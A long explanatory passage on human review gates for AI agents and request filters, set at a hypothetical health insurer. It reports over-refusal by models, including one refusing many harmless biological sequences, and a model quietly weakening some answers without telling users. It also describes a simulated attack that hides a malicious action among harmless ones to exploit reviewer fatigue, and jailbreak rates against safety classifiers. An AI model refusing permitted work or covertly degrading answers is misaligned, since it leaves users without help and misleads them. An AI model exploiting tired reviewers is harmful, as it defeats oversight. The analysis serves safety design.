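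Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

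This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution or type of work, and the model may have graded some sessions wrongly. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful, and the software flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 of the others, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be about 6% in manual mode and 2.5% in the other, even though serious harm was equally common in both.

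### Rare errors, and a machine that is usually right

Habituation depends on how often prompts appear. Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a clerk checks 180 a day, the clerk sees a wrong one about once every five or six working days, and learns from the payments in between to expect a correct one.

Breast cancer screening has the same problem, because few of the women screened have cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gave radiologists a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers. The radiologists who first read those mammograms in ordinary screening had found 61%. The study's readers also raised many more false alarms, so they were quicker to suspect cancer and not simply better at seeing it. They were different people from the original radiologists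 and used a simplified display, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Automation bias is a separate problem, and radiology has some of the best evidence on it. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then reassessed them six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed.

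On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so their false-negative rate rose from 29% to 61%. With AI, they also looked at slightly fewer points on the image per second (0.44 against 0.47), which fits the idea that an unmarked image made them search less.

The readers sometimes rejected the tool's marks, though. On 14 healthy cases where it wrongly marked something, they correctly cleared a median of 39% with AI and 21% without. The tool showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Or the readers may have become less inclined to call women back by the second round, which would lower the number of cancers found and raise the number of healthy women cleared. The study design can't fully rule this out, because every reader did the AI round second.

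AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the full paper in *Radiology* as a pilot study. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists as further limits that the researchers used one company's tool and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

An older experiment found an even larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and even that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

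AI support can still make radiologists more accurate overall, as it did in a study of screening mammograms reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But a tool can help with most cases and still do harm in the ones it gets wrong. Those cases matter more for a review gate, because the gate exists to catch the agent's mistakes.

This also makes it risky to multiply an AI tool's error rate by a radiologist's unaided error rate. Suppose the tool misses 10 cancers in 100. If the radiologist finds 71% of such cancers unaided but only 39% when the tool flags nothing, about six of the 10 will be missed. An insurer or hospital that multiplied the error rates would expect about three.

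Some reviewers interpret a case correctly and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and then decided what should happen to the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still followed the estimate in that second decision. A clinician at the insurer could likewise count six weeks of physiotherapy and still sign the refusal.

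### What a weak reviewer does to the value of a review

The earlier payment example assumed that a clerk catches 90% of wrong payments. With the trial's catch rates and everything else unchanged, including the $5 cost of a review, the same formula gives very different results:

| Share of wrong payments caught | Harm prevented per review | Harm prevented over 10,000 payments | Cost of 10,000 reviews |
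|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45.00 | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| 13.6% | $6.80 | $68,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

At 13.6%, review saves the insurer slightly more than it costs, and any delay that costs more than $1.80 per payment cancels the benefit. At 5%, the insurer would lose less money by letting every payment through. These figures aren't forecasts, because payment clerks do different work from coding testers. An insurer that has never measured its reviewers can't tell which row applies to it.

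The insurer can get better results from the same reviewer by choosing which payments to send for review. Suppose a rule picks out the payments to new accounts, and one in 100 of those is wrong. Even a reviewer who catches only 5% of the wrong payments then prevents an average of $25 of harm per review, five times what the review costs. The reviewer's time is better spent there, but the gate still isn't safe, because 95% of the wrong payments go out.

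### Three reviewers and 500 cases a day

Suppose a review takes two minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day available for reviews, enough for 180 cases. If the insurer's rules send 500 cases a day to people, three reviewers can handle them with room for 40 more, and they are busy 93% of the available time.

That sounds efficient, but cases don't arrive evenly. When several come in together, a queue forms, and reviewers who are nearly always busy have little spare time to clear it. For a single reviewer, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

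wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal. As u approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Three people who share one queue do better than one person alone, but they run into the same wall:

| Cases per day | Time busy | Average wait in a steady queue |
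|---|---|---|
| 400 | 74% | about 1 minute |
| 450 | 83% | about 3 minutes |
| 500 | 93% | about 8 minutes |
| 530 | 98% | about 35 minutes |
| Over 540 | 100% | keeps growing |

Raising the daily caseload from 500 to 530 adds 6% to the work but more than quadruples the wait. Losing one reviewer for a day is worse, because the other two finish only 360 of the 500 cases. The full team can clear 40 extra cases a day, so it needs three and a half days to catch up on the remaining 140.

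The team can also clear the queue by reading faster, which is tempting because a manager can see the queue but not the errors reviewers miss. Cutting each review from two minutes to one doubles the team's capacity in theory, but a reviewer who catches most errors in two minutes may catch few in one.

Software teams already face a surge of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. That is mildly reassuring, although a firm reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. Gao and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that developers merged code written partly by AI faster than purely human code, with fewer recorded comments and reviews.

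Turan simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired, using the same 125 coding actions as in the study of costs. The imaginary reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that the automated guard sent to the reviewer. The guard started with the actions it scored as riskiest.

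| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to a human reviewer was less safe than sending only the riskiest-looking two thirds or so. Reviewing the other third caught few extra dangers and left the reviewer more tired when checking the riskier actions.

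Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation shows what would follow if reviewers tired this way. The "two thirds" also depends on the examples, because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work nearly everything an agent does is routine, so the safest share to send to reviewers would probably be far smaller.

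A rough comparison with Anthropic's trial suggests that Turan's curve overestimates how much reviewers catch. The reviewer in Turan's model catches everything at first and still catches 20% when exhausted, whereas the testers in Anthropic's trial caught 17% when fresh.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack didn't work at all until the attacker had added about 100. This result depends on the same assumed curve, but the idea is plausible for an insurer, since someone could submit a fraudulent claim on the busiest day of the month.

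### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A dispute over claim reviews at Cigna, a large US health insurer, illustrates manual review with almost no reading time. Cigna's review system is more than a decade old and isn't an AI agent. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

The system, called PxDx, compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

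The documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At two minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 40 doctors working on them full time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

The economics resemble the formula for when review pays. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. A former executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. PxDx removed most of the cost of review, which made denying them profitable.

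Doctors were unlikely to hear about their mistakes, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. One patient who did appeal was a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna had called medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna turned down the first appeal and paid only after an outside doctor ruled that the test was justified, seven months after the test.

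Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them.

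Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. Three plaintiffs lost standing to sue over PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it. The health plan at issue required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met this requirement. Drozd said Cigna's reading lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language.

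That ruling concerned whether the case could go ahead, so no trial has yet established what the doctors did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, shows that they were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their arguments over whether the suit can cover a whole class of patients. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. Another class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

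### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The insurer could try having its reviewers judge each case before they see the agent's answer. In *Automation bias in action*, the readers saw the tool's marks while they searched. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants first searched each mammogram on their own, then saw the computer's marks and confirmed or changed their answer. They missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers the computer had correctly marked, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks immediately.

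Another experiment found almost no benefit from having radiologists judge before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category and had six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases. When they judged first, they changed their answer to match it in 33.9%. With only six readers, the two-point difference means little.

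Pesapane nevertheless advises trainees to judge first. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* lists this as the first of nine skills for the syllabus, along with writing down every disagreement with the AI. The two recommendations work best together, because the first judgement offers little protection if a reviewer can quietly switch to the agent's answer. Software that records the first judgement can compare it with the agent's answer and send any disagreement to a second person, even if the first reviewer would have given in.

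At the insurer, Dr Brandt would see the claim, the policy clause and the physiotherapy record, and answer "covered" or "not covered" before the proposed refusal appeared. This takes longer than checking someone else's conclusion, so it suits a few dozen serious refusals a day better than 500 payments.

Some evidence also supports richer prompts. When Pesapane and colleagues showed readers heatmaps of the areas behind each AI recommendation, the readers followed wrong recommendations about half as often, 17.8% of the time when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. The heatmap round was the last of three, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers also warn that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

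Showing evidence on both sides may be safer than explaining the machine's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes one experiment in which clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another in which they saw similar past cases. Accuracy improved in both, but the experiments had only 10 and 16 participants, so the results are promising at best. The "other physiotherapy entries" on the insurer's screen follow the same principle.

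The case for fewer prompts rests on the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial, Turan's assumed curve and practitioners' reports. Whether removing prompts helps also depends on who chooses which ones to remove. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote their own standing rules. The standing rules stopped the least overreach. Participants mostly set these rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them later in the day, and they then approved most of the overreach. The insurer would do better to write the rules centrally and to avoid some prompts by denying the agent tools it doesn't need.

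If performance falls during a session, rotating reviewers every hour should help, but none of these studies tested whether a break restores attention. Even if it did so completely, rotation in Anthropic's trial could at best have kept everyone at the early rate of 17%. In the payment example, that would be worth $8.50 per review, which is more than $2.50 but far less than $45.

Of these tools, seeded tests have the best support for measuring reviewers, though not for improving them. Anthropic's trial shows that they can reveal a failure that wouldn't show up in an approval log, where 910 approvals look the same whether or not anybody read the command. The insurer needs to run enough tests to estimate a reviewer's catch rate with useful precision. If a reviewer catches eight of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be from about 45% to 95%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows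 to roughly 71% to 87%. At two minutes each, 100 tests take a little over three hours of review time, which is manageable in a month with more than 10,000 cases.

If a reviewer approves a planted action, the software must cancel it, or the test will send a wrong refusal to a patient. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Planting refusals with the wrong patient's name would test whether Dr Brandt notices wrong names, but would give little evidence about whether Dr Brandt notices miscounted weeks of physiotherapy.

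Planting errors may even improve attention by making errors less rare. If one real case in 1,000 is wrong and the insurer plants one error in every 100 cases, reviewers meet an error about 11 times as often as before. The screening study suggests that people who expect more errors find more of them, but also raise more false alarms. None of these studies tested this on people who approve an agent's actions, but an insurer that already runs seeded tests could do so by varying how many errors it plants.

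## Intercepting requests that should not be carried out

Reviewers have limited attention, so an insurer benefits if improper requests never reach them. The request filter is supposed to stop these requests before the agent opens any files. But a request can be improper for two reasons, and a filter that detects one well may be useless for the other.

### Prohibited and unauthorised requests

A request is prohibited if nobody is allowed to make it. For example, nobody at the insurer may have the agent forge a physiotherapist's letter. A request is unauthorised if some people are allowed to make it but the person asking is not. The clinician reviewing Priya Nair's claim may ask the agent to "Summarise Priya Nair's medical file", but a curious colleague may not make the same request.

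Software can often recognise a prohibited request from its text, but recognising an unauthorised one requires information about who is asking and what that person may see.

Computer security has many requests of the second kind. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four classes:

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
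| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Security professionals do the work in the second row every day, with the system owner's permission. Anthropic writes that the difference between the legitimate and harmful cases is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It couldn't determine this for most users, so it blocked the whole class of requests, including those from professionals.

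Days after the release, Anthropic had the same problem with a simpler fact, its users' nationality. After learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. A content filter couldn't have enforced the order, because the text of a request doesn't show the user's nationality.

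### A handler asks for a colleague's file

Suppose J. Osei, the claims handler, types, "Pull up Priya Nair's medical file and tell me why Nair has been off since August." Nair works at the next desk and is also insured by the company.

The filter first establishes who is asking. It takes Osei's identity and role from the login and ignores anything the message says about them, so adding "I'm covering for the medical director" would make no difference. It then works out what Osei wants and writes it in a fixed form:

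```
Who:      J. Osei, claims handler, northern region
Action:   read
What:     medical file of member 55102 (Priya Nair)
Purpose:  none found; no claim number
```

Next, the filter checks whether Osei is entitled to the file. The claims system shows no open claim for Nair assigned to Osei. The personnel system lists Nair as a current employee, and only a separate staff-claims team may read current employees' files. The filter also checks the purpose of the request. A claim number would have supplied one, but the insurer doesn't accept curiosity about an absence as a purpose.

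The filter can then respond in one of five ways. Small changes to the story lead to different responses:

| Response | Situation |
|---|---|
| Allow | Osei asks for the file of Maria Alvarez, whose claim Osei is handling |
| Ask for a reason | Osei is covering for a sick handler and opens a claim from another region |
| Send to a person | The system has assigned Nair's own claim to Osei by mistake |
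| Answer in reduced form | Osei is planning the rota and needs Nair's return date, which the staff calendar shows without a diagnosis |
| Refuse | Osei asks for Nair's diagnosis and has no claim to work on |

Osei's actual request belongs in the last row. Refusing it with "you may not open Nair's psychiatric records" would disclose that Nair has some. It is safer to tell Osei that he or she can't open this member's file and that a supervisor can assign the claim if there is one.

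Asking for a reason does not reliably prevent improper access, because an employee who is merely curious can type "claim query". But it creates a record that a privacy officer can compare with the claims Osei was working on that day, and knowing this may deter some people.

### Entitlement belongs in the database

Relying on the filter to turn away improper requests would fail, even with honest staff, if the insurer gave the agent a master account that can read every file. Suppose Osei properly asks the agent to find earlier claims similar to Alvarez's. The filter allows the request because nothing in it indicates that the agent will open Nair's file. The agent then searches the claims, and Nair's is one of the files it opens.

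The database should therefore make the decision about each file. The agent searches with Osei's permissions, and the database returns only what Osei may see. The rule can be short:

```
A handler may read a medical file if
    the handler has an open claim for that patient, and
    the patient is not a current employee.
```

The staff-claims team may read the files of current employees.
```

This rule gives the same result however Osei phrases the request, and an auditor can read the rule. It gives wrong results when the records are out of date, for example because a supervisor reassigned a claim by phone, but those errors are easier to find and correct than a language model's misreading of a sentence. The rule also leaves the agent with fewer permissions to misuse.

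A language model is useful for judgments that depend on meaning, such as interpreting "what's wrong with Priya" as a request for a diagnosis or checking whether a typed reason relates to the claim. If the insurer has three members named Priya Nair, the model can flag the need to ask which one is meant. But the model should only be able to make the filter stricter. If it classifies Osei's request as harmless but the database denies access, access remains denied. A separate action check can then examine what the agent does with the files it is allowed to open.

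OpenAI controls access to its less restricted security models in a similar way, through a programme called Daybreak that has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's help pages, once an organisation is approved, an administrator must still switch on Daybreak for each project that will use it, and then switch on the specific model. Only administrators can see or change these settings, so a programmer can't get access by giving the model a good reason.

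Access rules can't detect a bad purpose in someone who is entitled to the data. Osei is allowed to open Alvarez's file for the back-scan claim, and could also read ten-year-old psychiatric notes while in it. The insurer can reduce but not eliminate this risk by limiting access for each type of claim to the relevant parts of the record.

### Keywords, trained classifiers and written policies

When a filter has to judge meaning, the insurer can choose among three methods. The oldest is a list of forbidden words. The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), suggests a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Keyword rules are fast and cheap to run, but they block legitimate requests and miss improper ones. A rule that stops any request containing "HIV" would block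 every legitimate HIV claim and miss a question about why Nair takes a particular medicine.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain banned chemicals.

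Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

The newer version works in two stages. First, a probe applies a simple formula to numbers the main model has already calculated while producing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore doesn't cause a refusal.

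Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They also paid people to attack it and three other designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
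|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A breach counted as serious if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

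The final design uses far less compute, but its other gains are less certain. Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, from the 0.38% it originally published to 0.05%. Compared with the separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves, the drop is about a third, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the share of harmless traffic refused is at most 0.05%.

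The last design's breach rate is based on one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, the attackers would have found about four. Even at that rate, they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine, so the last design may not be much harder to break.

The third method is to give a model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The insurer could change its rules by editing a paragraph. Changing a trained classifier takes longer. When Anthropic revised its biology filter in 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules, then had to produce new training data and retrain the classifier.

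Accuracy is the main weakness of these filters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly in a test that applied several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. One wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, so these scores understate the models' accuracy on each policy. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score 47% if its errors were independent.

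On two public test sets, the larger model had F1 scores of 83% and 79%. F1 combines the share of bad cases a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a filter with 80% on both has an F1 of 80%. The score depends on how common bad cases are in the test, so it would be lower at an insurer where only one request in 1,000 is improper.

OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading models can do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that they are slow and take a lot of compute to run on everything. It uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal version examines. OpenAI recommends the method where the subject is subtle, examples are scarce and speed matters less than a clear explanation. The insurer fits this description fairly well because it has few examples of nosy requests to train on. However, the model's written reasoning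 can include invented content that doesn't match the policy, so the insurer shouldn't copy it into the log as the official reason for a refusal.

Any of these filters can miss a request that someone has disguised or divided into harmless-looking parts.

### Why most alarms are false

If unauthorised requests are rarer than in the first base-rate example, even a much more accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the insurer's staff make 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are unauthorised. A filter that catches 95% of the unauthorised requests and wrongly stops 1% of the legitimate ones raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 (8.7%) are correct.

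The insurer might try to improve the filter in several ways:

| Filter | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Catches every unauthorised request | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Wrongly stops 0.1% instead of 1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| A second check examines every alarm | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Catching the last five unauthorised requests barely changes the result, because nearly all the alarms come from the 99,900 legitimate requests. Cutting the false-positive rate changes it far more.

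The last row assumes a second check that confirms 95% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones. Adding this check lets through ten unauthorised requests instead of five, and it works this well only if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other, which helps to explain why combining the probe with a classifier did better.

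The staff time required also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each of the 1,094 alarms, the work takes about 36 hours, or six days of one reviewer's time. If staff instead have to type a reason, and doing so takes 20 seconds, the 999 honest requests take them five and a half hours. The privacy officer can then concentrate on reasons that don't match a claim. An uncertain alarm should therefore trigger a response that takes little staff time, and the filter should refuse only requests that are almost certainly dishonest.

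The insurer doesn't need a probabilistic filter for a request like Osei's. The database records whether Osei has a claim for Nair, so it can refuse access if there isn't one.

### China's limits on refusing too little and too much

The Chinese standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025, is unusual because it addresses both refusing too little and refusing too much. It requires providers of public AI services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to produce illegal or harmful content, and to answer all others.

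An appendix marked "for reference" gives the numbers and describes how to test a service. The service should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of two banks, one of each kind, and each bank must contain at least 500. The bank of legitimate questions covers subjects that an overcautious filter might block, such as China's political system, ethnicity, religion and health.

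These thresholds are less strict than they sound. If a filter at the insurer wrongly stopped 5% of legitimate requests and caught 95 of the 100 unauthorised ones, it would raise 5,090 alarms, only 1.9% of them correct. The comparison is a little unfair because the test uses deliberately sensitive questions, while most of the insurer's requests are routine. The test sample is also so small that a service with a true refusal rate of 7% on legitimate questions would pass a 300-question test about one time in ten.

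The bank of forbidden questions has to cover 17 risks, including incitement, violence, pornography and several kinds of discrimination. The refusal test therefore covers only prohibited content, so a model could pass it and still show Nair's file to everyone in the building.

### What over-refusal costs

Over-refusal means refusing legitimate requests (false positives). A low average rate can hide a much higher rate for some users, because the errors fall mainly on people whose work resembles something dangerous. Suppose biologists make 1% of requests, and a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, all of them from biologists. The filter then wrongly refuses one in 20 of the biologists' requests.

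*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs, measured how often three Claude models declined to engage with sequences from toxins and with harmless ones:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences nearly six times as often as Opus 4.8. Its refusal rate for toxins was only slightly higher, and that difference could be due to chance, so its extra caution added little or no protection. Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through. It rejected only one sequence, which was harmless, and the reason it gave was that the sequence contained invalid codes.

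A refusal also doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger. The model may have reacted only to the topic, which would explain why Sonnet 5 refused so many harmless sequences.

Anthropic sometimes accepts over-refusal on purpose. When it released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, in Anthropic's tests, the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Good and bad uses are also hard to tell apart. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

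The filter affected patients and clinicians because it stopped ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, but this relative figure doesn't show how many harmless questions the filter still stops. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

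SC Media reported that security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, had also found Fable 5 blocking harmless tasks. Anthropic had described the model's safeguards at launch as "still stricter than would be ideal". Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades" and unlikely to stop the most determined attackers. If Maor is right, the safeguards hinder security professionals' work, while the most determined attackers can partly avoid them.

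Anthropic then made the filter stricter, after Amazon researchers had found a way around it. The new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the extra refusals gave little direct protection against that use, though the company was also trying to get the government's export controls lifted.

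The next version, Fable 5.1, interrupted coding sessions about 60% less often on security grounds, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. A company can reduce over-refusal by making its filter more accurate or by permitting more, and a figure like 60% doesn't show how much each contributed.

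### Rerouting to a weaker model

Sending a suspicious request to a weaker model is one way to give a reduced answer. The user still gets some help, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused. OpenAI also takes this approach, and its *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious security work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company admits that it sometimes reroutes legitimate work, and it provides a way to report mistakes.

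When a company offers the same model with two sets of safeguards, testers can measure the loss in quality. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be chance, but Anthropic says that its safeguards probably lower Fable's scores. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so outside testers can't count on them staying the same.

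Users need to know when a switch has happened. OpenAI lists the answering model in its request logs and has added notices to its coding tool. Anthropic tells users when Fable 5 hands over a security or biology request. But Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would also quietly weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers and developers objected within hours, arguing that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't.

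The critics have a strong case, because people can look for help elsewhere after a refusal but may rely on an answer if they don't know it was weakened. For example, if a filter mistakes an insurer's toxicology claim for dangerous research, a weaker model may assess the claim without the insurer noticing. The insurer should therefore log which model produced each conclusion and show this to the reviewer.

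### Verified-access programmes

AI companies now let some professionals bypass part of the filtering by proving who they are. Applicants to OpenAI's programme may have to describe their organisation and their planned defensive work, and OpenAI warns that approval isn't automatic. Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key, which makes it harder for anyone else to use their approval.

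Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users get help with high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw to test a system, but a standard application doesn't allow prohibited uses such as ransomware. A second programme covers the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 is available only through these programmes, and only a set of US organisations had access when Anthropic announced it.

Verification confirms who the user is, and perhaps their occupation, but not whether they have permission for a particular job. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a verified researcher could still use the model on somebody else's network without permission. Both companies therefore keep some safeguards on after approval. OpenAI warns on its help pages that even approved users may have requests blocked, slowed or rerouted if the requests look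 risky or too ambiguous.

Mistakes in verification can be more disruptive than mistakes about single requests, because they affect everything a person does with the model. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says Anthropic's programme admitted them instantly, but OpenAI rejected them even though their identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user reported losing approved access overnight on August 19 and then being told that the account might be ineligible.

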